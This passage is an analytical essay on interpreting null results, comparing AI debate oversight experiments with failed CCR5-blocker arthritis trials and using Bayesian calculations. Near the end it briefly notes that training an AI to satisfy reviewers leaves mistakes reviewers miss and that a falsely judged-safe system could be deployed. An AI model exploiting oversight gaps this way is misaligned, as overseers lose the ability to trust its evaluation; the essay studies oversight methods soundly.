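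Michael and colleagues also classified the 24 errors in debates, using categories that resemble links in the chain of engagement. In 11 cases the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in nine the judge had missed a clear argument. An error could belong to both categories. The team examined only wrong verdicts, so we don't know how often the same faults occurred in debates that judges got right.

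### Whether the 2023 result was positive

When habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*, shared the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the result was effectively negative. The commenter was sceptical of debate but had still expected a larger effect. The experiment had four conditions, and the only difference in accuracy that the paper reported as significant had a p-value of 0.04. The commenter also suspected that academics have an incentive to present any result as a success.

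Julian Michael replied that he saw the result as genuinely positive. From the start, the team had cared most about comparing human debate with human consultancy, so they had not corrected for the other comparisons. Each debate took about two hours of people's time, which kept the sample small, and the expertise gap came only from reading a story that takes about 30 minutes to read. As for academic incentives, members of the same group had published the two null results.

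Another of the paper's authors added that more careful judges could probably have avoided many of the errors in debates. The two best judges, both members of the research team, were right in all 36 of their debates, while the other judges were right in 94 of 118, or about 80%. The perfect record is encouraging, but it exaggerates what careful judging can achieve because those two judges were picked out after the results were known.

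The sceptic is right that this experiment's evidence is weak. The team also did not randomly assign sessions to debate or consultancy over the whole period. They began collecting debates in February 2023 and developed consultancy only in June, so participants had more practice with debate. Adjusting for differences between judges left the result barely significant (p = 0.0487).

An estimated gain of 10 points, with an interval from about 0 to 21, should not be called "negative". Khan and colleagues later found the same 10-point gap with human judges and AI debaters, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the earlier gain. Their experiment also hid the story from the judges and compared debate with consultancy, so it did not show which of the changes since 2022 mattered.

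The 2023 experiment also contained a null result. With GPT-4 as the debater or consultant, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. The interval for this comparison runs from about −15 to +11 points, so it could easily have missed a 10-point gain. It is therefore weak evidence that skilled debaters made the difference, even though the judges and rules were the same. Consultancy was also harder to beat because GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one.

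### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The easiest next step is to check judges' accuracy in the pilot for the two-turn study, which needs no new participants. Judges in the pilot answered without a time limit before they could see the story. Some had only the quotations, and others also had the arguments. Parrish and colleagues reported how long these judgements took but not how accurate they were. If the arguments improved accuracy, access to the story would become the leading explanation for the null results.

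After that, four experiments would cover the main explanations that remain. Each changes one thing and assigns judges at random.

| Experiment | What changes | What a clear difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Show new judges the 2023 debates, in full or as quotations only | Whether judges see the arguments | Arguments add something to the evidence, at least when the story is hidden |
| Repeat the two-turn study, with and without arguments, and hide the story from half of each group | Access to the story | Arguments help only judges who cannot look for the answer themselves |
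| Replace the honest side's argument with an expert's statement of the decisive point | Quality of the honest argument | The original arguments were too weak |
| Stop half of a new set of debates after two turns and let the rest continue | Number of turns | Two turns were too few |

If judges understood the expert's statement and still chose the wrong answer, better-written arguments would not have helped them in the 2022 debates. The experiment that varies the number of turns should use the same debaters in both groups, and judges should not ask questions in either. If longer debates make no difference, a further comparison could let judges ask questions.

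The hidden-story experiment has four groups because it tests whether the arguments' effect changes when judges can't see the story. If accuracy is around 75%, detecting a 10-point change in that effect takes about 590 independent judgements per group, or 2,360 in all. At five minutes each and $16 an hour, the judges would cost about $3,100. The arguments already exist, and the team has published the opening ones.

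The experiment on turns would cost far more with human debaters. Current AI models could debate instead, if researchers first checked that the models use evidence as well as skilled people do. Using AI judges would be riskier because the stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues warn that a model may have read them in training.

### The diagnosis

The single-turn study is good evidence that short arguments add little to quotations for hurried judges who can search the story. The two-turn study suggests that more time and one round of replies do not change this, though its estimate is less precise. The most likely reasons for the null results are that judges could look for the answers themselves and that the comparison group already had each side's best evidence. Neither study tested a debate in which the judge depends on the debaters and can keep questioning them.

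| Check | What the researchers measured | What it suggests | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges received and used the decisive points | Argument quality, time spent, and judges' own accounts | Single-turn judges probably skimmed the arguments; two-turn judges probably read them | Whether the arguments contained the decisive points and judges understood them |
| There was enough argument, and it was good enough | Accuracy with different time limits and after a second turn | A little more time or argument does not help | Whether a long exchange with questions would |
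| Judges and questions left room to improve | Accuracy with the story alone and with quotations | There was room, but judges could find many answers themselves | How many questions an argument could have settled |
| The design could have shown a benefit | The gain from quotations | The single-turn study could detect a modest gain; the two-turn study is less certain | Whether debate would have beaten consultancy under the 2022 conditions |

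## When a null result counts against the idea itself

A null result counts against the idea behind a treatment only if the treatment had a fair test. The 2022 debate experiments were not a fair test of debate, mainly because judges could search the story for answers themselves. Trials of CCR5 blockers in rheumatoid arthritis came much closer. Three companies each tested a different drug that blocked the same receptor, and none helped patients.

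### Three drugs that blocked CCR5

In rheumatoid arthritis, immune cells move from the blood into the lining of the joints and keep it inflamed. Many of these cells carry CCR5, a receptor that responds to chemical signals and helps guide the cells to inflamed tissue. Researchers hoped blocking CCR5 would keep the cells out of the joints. A CCR5 blocker had eased arthritis in monkeys. Some studies had also found that people with a mutation that reduces CCR5 were less likely to have the disease, though others had not.

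The last two columns of the table give the share of patients who improved by at least 20% on a standard set of arthritis measures. None of the drugs did significantly better than placebo.

| Drug | Company | Patients | Length | On the drug | On placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCH351125 | Schering-Plough | 32 | 4 weeks | 20% | 33% |
| Maraviroc | Pfizer | 110 | 12 weeks | 28% | 21% |
| AZD5672 | AstraZeneca | 371 | 12 weeks | No dose significantly better than placebo | |

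In *CCR5 blockade in rheumatoid arthritis* (2010), van Kuijk, Vergunst and colleagues considered three other explanations for the failure of SCH351125 before blaming its target, CCR5. The dose was probably high enough, because half as much had clear effects in people with HIV, a virus that can use CCR5 to enter cells. The four-week trial was probably long enough, because effective arthritis drugs change the joint lining within two weeks. It probably also had enough patients, because earlier trials of a similar design had been large enough to detect drugs that worked.

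The team took samples of joint lining from 13 patients before and after treatment. Effective arthritis drugs reduce the number of macrophages, a type of immune cell, in this tissue, but SCH351125 did not. The treatment therefore seems to have failed at the step where it should have kept cells out of the joint, although only eight of the 13 patients had taken the drug.

Maraviroc was already an approved HIV drug when it failed in an arthritis trial. In *Maraviroc, a chemokine receptor-5 antagonist, fails to demonstrate efficacy*, Fleishaker, Garcia Meijide and colleagues (2012) found the failure somewhat surprising, because the same dose had occupied more than 90% of CCR5 receptors in an earlier study. But that study enrolled healthy people and people with HIV. The arthritis trial report does not give occupancy in its own patients or in their joints, and BIIB122's results in Parkinson's patients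 show how far blood and the diseased tissue may differ.

The AZD5672 trial was the most informative of the three. AstraZeneca tested four doses, from 20 to 150 mg a day, so a single badly chosen dose could not explain the failure. Another group of patients took etanercept, an established arthritis drug, and did significantly better than those on placebo or AZD5672. The trial could therefore detect a benefit, although the etanercept patients knew what they were taking, which may have exaggerated their improvement.

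Lebre, Vergunst and colleagues (2011), in *Why CCR2 and CCR5 Blockade Failed*, then tested the idea without any of the three drugs. They took monocytes, the blood cells that become macrophages, from people with rheumatoid arthritis and watched whether they moved towards a chemical signal. An antibody against CCR5 worked, because it stopped the cells from moving towards a signal that acts on that receptor, but it did not stop them from moving towards fluid from arthritic joints. Blocking a related receptor, CCR2, at the same time made no significant difference, but blocking a third receptor, CCR1, did.

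Monocytes apparently have other ways of reaching an inflamed joint. The result comes from a laboratory experiment with cells from eight patients, and some of its researchers had also worked on the SCH351125 trial. But it is a useful addition to the trials because problems with a drug's dose or absorption could not have caused it.

Animal experiments would not have settled the matter. *Chemokine Receptor 5 Antagonism Causes Reduction in Joint Inflammation*, a 2021 study, found that maraviroc eased arthritis in mice, nearly a decade after the drug had failed to do so in patients.

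### How far a null result should lower belief

A short calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the test. Its inputs are illustrative. Suppose researchers start with a probability of 0.5 that an idea is right. An adequate test misses a real effect 20% of the time. If the test is inadequate or the idea is wrong, the result is null 95% of the time. Let a be the probability that the test was adequate. Then

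P(null, if the idea is right) = 0.2a + 0.95(1 − a),

P(null, if the idea is wrong) = 0.95.

Because both possibilities started at 0.5, the probability that the idea is right after a null result is the first figure divided by the sum of the two. If a is 0.9, this is

0.275 / (0.275 + 0.95) ≈ 0.22.

If a is only 0.3, it is

0.725 / (0.725 + 0.95) ≈ 0.43.

A null result from a doubtful test therefore hardly changes the probability that the idea is right. It also gives researchers a reason to trust the test less, because inadequate tests produce null results more often. In the second case, the probability that the test was adequate falls from 0.30 to about 0.21.

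Measurements made during the experiment can then be more informative than the result. If the researchers in the second case later establish that their test was adequate, the probability that the idea is right falls from 0.43 to 0.17, and if they find it was inadequate, the probability returns to 0.5.

The calculation assumes that, before the result was known, sound and unsound ideas were equally likely to get an adequate test. This may be false. In Pfizer's review, for example, well-understood targets may have had both better measurements and better prospects.

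Three null results can be much stronger evidence than one, but only if the tests do not share a fault. The table uses the same inputs and assumes that, for a given idea and test quality, chance affects each test separately.

| Probability that a test was adequate | Idea after one null result | Idea after three, if each test's adequacy is independent | Idea after three, if all the tests are adequate or none is |
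|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.41 |

The CCR5 trials fall between the last two columns. The drugs had different chemistry, and different companies chose the doses, so a flaw in one molecule could not explain all three failures. But all three were pills, and they may all have left too many receptors free in the joint, a possibility Lebre and colleagues could not completely exclude. Many patients had also had arthritis for years, which would matter if CCR5 is important only at the start of the disease.

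Oversight experiments can share faults too. The two null results of 2022 came from largely the same team, used the same kind of story and let judges search the text, so together they are much weaker evidence than two unrelated failures would be. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns about the same mistake with positive results. Ten papers may each suggest that an AI system is safe, but if all ten depend on one unproven assumption, treating them as independent produces far too much confidence. The paper adds that research by AI agents may be especially prone to this problem because the agents share training data and weights.

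### Genetic evidence about a target

Human genetics can provide evidence about a drug target without relying on any one drug. People who inherit a variant that weakens a gene have had less of its protein, or a less active form of it, since before birth. If they get a disease less often than other people, the protein probably contributes to that disease. Poor absorption, a low dose or missed pills cannot affect this comparison.

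Genetic evidence can also help explain a failure. Darapladib, a drug that blocks the enzyme Lp-PLA2, did not reduce cardiovascular disease in randomised trials. Gregson, Freitag and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic invalidation of Lp-PLA2 as a therapeutic target*, then studied genetic variants that lower the enzyme's activity in 72,657 people with coronary heart disease and 110,218 without it. Their results counted against the enzyme as a target, so a better version of darapladib would probably have failed too.

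In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) checked 29,476 pairings of a drug target and a disease against genetic studies to find out how well genetics predicts success in general. Pairings with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to the market as those without it. The figure was 3.7 when the evidence came from disorders caused by a single gene, where researchers can usually be surer which gene is responsible.

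In most disease areas, genetic support made the most difference in phases II and III and the least in phase I. Phase I mostly tests safety, so we would expect this pattern if genetic support mainly indicates whether changing the target helps patients.

Even with genetic support, a drug programme is more likely to fail than succeed. Supported programmes succeed 2.6 times as often as unsupported ones, so if 10% of unsupported programmes succeed, 26% of supported ones do. Most genes linked to a disease have not led to a drug. Minikel and colleagues give the example of type 2 diabetes, where marketed drugs target four of the 19 genes with single-gene evidence. Of the 862 genes found through studies of common variants, marketed drugs target only three that lack single-gene evidence.

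Researchers also discovered most of the genetic support after the drug programmes had begun. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that earlier estimates of this kind may not show how much genetics would help a company choose its next target. King, Davis and Degner (2019) partly address this concern in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, where they found that evidence from single-gene disorders also predicted later approvals.

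In *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to sort the reasons researchers had given for stopping 28,561 trials early. Only 7.6% had stopped because of negative results, such as a lack of efficacy. The odds of having genetic support were 39% lower for these trials than for others. Trials stopped by the COVID-19 pandemic had about as much genetic support as others, which is reassuring because the pandemic had nothing to do with whether a drug's target was sound.

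Unexpectedly, trials that stopped because too few patients enrolled also had less genetic support. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues suspect that some sponsors had lost confidence in the idea but reported only the recruitment problem. If so, stated reasons for stopping can hide an idea failure as well as an implementation failure. The analysis also left out problems such as poor drug delivery, so it cannot show why any particular trial failed.

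CCR5 shows another limit of genetic evidence. Fleishaker and colleagues point out that the mutation, if it protects, acts before the disease begins, whereas their patients had been ill for almost eight years on average. Genetic evidence reflects the effect of a lifelong change in the target, and a drug that makes the same change late in a disease may do nothing.

In the calculation, independent evidence of this kind changes the starting probability. A null result from a test with a 0.9 chance of being adequate lowers an idea's probability from 0.5 to 0.22. If strong evidence had already put that probability at 0.8, the same result would lower it only to 0.54, and from a starting point of 0.2 it would fall to 0.07.

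### Testing the principles behind oversight

Oversight has no close equivalent of a gene variant, but researchers could test the principle behind a protocol without running all of it. The tests described here are inferred from the drug examples.

Debate depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. To test this, researchers could ask experts who know the answers to write the best case for both the right and the wrong answer, with equal time and pay for each. Other experts would try to improve both cases until they ran out of ideas. Judges would then read both cases and choose an answer. If the cases were equally well prepared, 50% accuracy would mean that defending the right answer had given no advantage.

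A poor result could not be due to weak AI debaters, just as Lebre's result could not be due to a badly absorbed pill. Researchers should also compare judges' accuracy with the early and final drafts. If judges choose the right answer 70% of the time with early drafts but 55% with final ones, skilled argument is making it harder to tell truth from falsehood, and debate would probably work less well with more capable debaters. If accuracy rises instead, that supports the principle.

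The evidence on whether true claims have a general advantage in debate is mixed. In Khan and colleagues' debates about stories, skill helped the side with the right answer more than the other side, but Engels and colleagues found that debater skill had no effect on questions about common falsehoods. Beth Barnes's point about hidden meanings in a text suggests that the advantage also depends on the kind of question. Researchers would need to repeat the test in several subjects, with different experts, before concluding that true claims have no general advantage.

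Other protocols divide a hard task into subtasks and ask people to judge each one. Bowkis and colleagues write that this helps as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They say it is an open question how often that holds in alignment research. They suggest studying this with tasks that only experts can check, or with finished research too recent to be in a model's training data. One group of non-experts could judge whole pieces of work while another judged the parts.

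Easier subtasks would not be enough by themselves. Suppose an argument has 20 steps and a judge assesses each one with 95% accuracy. If the errors are independent, the judge will approve every step of a sound argument only

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36% of the time.

Researchers therefore also need to measure the accuracy of the combined verdict. Combining verdicts is even harder when each is a probability and their uncertainties are related. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols do not handle this adequately.

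### Limits on blaming the implementation

Someone who believes in an idea can blame the test for every null result, saying that the dose was too low, the debaters were too weak or the judges were in a hurry. The calculation seems to support this response, since a null result counts less against the idea when the test is in doubt. Critics can't dismiss these excuses out of hand, because Pfizer's review suggests that many trials may not have tested the mechanism.

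Seo and Woo (2026), in *Clinically Anchored GPCR Drug Discovery*, discuss vercirnon, a Crohn's disease drug that blocked CCR9, a receptor that guides immune cells to the gut. It succeeded in phase II but failed in phase III. Seo and Woo think the cells probably reached the gut by other routes, because a drug that blocks a different step in the same process does work. But nobody reported how many receptors vercirnon had blocked in the gut lining, so nobody can now tell whether it was too weak there.

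Seo and Woo would require anyone returning to CCR9 to take that measurement before starting another large trial. More broadly, they propose a scorecard with rules, fixed in advance, for stopping a programme that has certain weaknesses, however well it scores elsewhere. One such weakness is a missing link between a drug's biological effect and the patient's outcome. The scorecard separated successes from failures in past programmes, but Seo and Woo already knew how those had ended, and they say it still needs testing on new ones.

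Researchers can make a failure harder to excuse by deciding beforehand how large an effect they are looking for. For early studies of psychiatric drugs, Zhu recommends basing that size on how impaired patients are, how much improvement would matter to them and how much the measurements vary.

A stopping rule fixed in advance also prevents researchers from continuing a trial until they like the result. Pfizer designed the maraviroc trial to detect a benefit of 25 percentage points and planned to stop it about halfway if the drug's advantage over placebo was below 4.5 points. The difference at that stage was −0.1 points. By a rough calculation, a drug with a true 25-point benefit would have fallen below the threshold about 6% of the time.

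The rule was much less reliable for smaller benefits. A drug with a true benefit of 10 points would have fallen below the cutoff about a third of the time. When Fleishaker and colleagues analysed all 110 patients, maraviroc was slightly ahead, with a 90% interval of −6 to +22 points for the difference. The trial therefore ruled out the benefit that Pfizer had planned for but not a smaller one, and the case against CCR5 depends heavily on the larger AZD5672 trial.

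A debate experiment could use a similar rule. Suppose a team plans 1,470 judgements per group to detect a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65%, and will stop halfway if the observed gain is below 1 percentage point. The team would wrongly stop about 6% of the time if the true gain were 5 points. If debate made no difference, the team would stop about 65% of the time, and each stop would save half of the planned judgements.

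Researchers can stop an experiment and still keep the idea behind it, so they also need a limit on attempts to rescue that idea. A reasonable rule is that each new explanation of a null result must predict something that the old results do not already show and that a further experiment could prove wrong.

Lebre and colleagues offered an explanation of this kind for CCR1, the receptor that did matter in their laboratory test. CCR1 blockers had mostly failed in patients too. In an early trial, patients took one of these drugs every eight hours, and the number of macrophages in their joints fell markedly. The drug then failed in a larger trial, where patients took a reformulated version twice a day and had lower levels of the drug in their bodies. Lebre and colleagues suggested that the drug must block nearly all CCR1 receptors all the time to work. If they are right, a blocker that does this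 will help patients.

Another CCR1 blocker, CCX354-C, provides a partial test. *Chemokine receptor CCR1 antagonist CCX354-C treatment for rheumatoid arthritis* describes a 12-week trial in 160 patients. According to *Targeting the Chemokine System in Rheumatoid Arthritis and Vasculitis*, 39% of patients improved on placebo, 43% on 100 mg twice a day and 52% on 200 mg once a day. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 13-point difference between the once-daily dose and placebo has a 95% interval from roughly −6 to +32, so it could be due to chance.

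The results also give no sign that steadier blocking works better. Two smaller doses a day normally keep the drug's level in the body steadier than one large dose, yet the patients who took two did slightly worse. The difference between these groups is too uncertain to refute the explanation. A better test would measure how many receptors the drug blocks just before the next dose, when its level is lowest.

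Explanations for null results in debate can meet the same standard. If the 2022 experiments failed because judges could search the story, the arguments should start to help once researchers hide the story. The explanation that the debaters weren't good enough makes no prediction until someone specifies how good they need to be and how to measure it. A team might allow itself two attempts to rescue an idea, each with a prediction written down beforehand. If both tests have a 0.9 chance of being adequate and share no fault, two null results lower the probability that the idea is right from 0.5 to about 0.08.

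### The costs of stopping too early or too late

A company that gives up on a target too early may deprive patients of a useful treatment, as nearly happened with mepolizumab for severe asthma. If it waits too long, more patients take a drug that does not help them, and less money is left for other ideas. Each further trial is expensive, so companies often have to decide on incomplete evidence.

Oversight researchers can usually afford another attempt, so there is little excuse for abandoning debate because of a test that was probably inadequate.

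But the models change between repetitions, whereas maraviroc is the same molecule every year. If a protocol fails with one model and succeeds with its successor, the first result may have been a mistake, or the new model may argue better. Researchers can separate these explanations by running both models on the same questions, but only while the old model is available. This is a reason to include at least one model with downloadable weights in every experiment.

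A false success may do more harm than a false failure. In drug development, a larger trial usually follows a misleading phase II result before many patients take the drug, as happened with iniparib. But these safeguards can fail. Regulators approved avacopan, a drug for inflamed blood vessels, based on one main trial. Seo and Woo report that a journal later retracted the trial's paper because of undisclosed changes to how researchers had judged the outcomes. The European Commission revoked the drug's authorisation in August 2026.

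Oversight may have no equivalent of phase III. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a developer who wrongly concludes that an AI system is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error, with possibly catastrophic results. Training a system to satisfy human reviewers makes this wrong conclusion more likely, because the mistakes that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. A false failure could also be very harmful if it led researchers to abandon the only protocol that would have worked, but they could correct it with another experiment.

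Researchers should therefore need less evidence to keep studying a protocol than to rely on it. Suppose a null result has lowered an idea to 0.22 and the team runs another test, this time an adequate one that would detect a real effect 80% of the time. With the usual 5% chance of a false positive, the probability that a success is false is

(0.78 × 0.05) / (0.78 × 0.05 + 0.22 × 0.80) ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

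With a 0.5% chance of a false positive, which requires a larger sample, it is about 2%.
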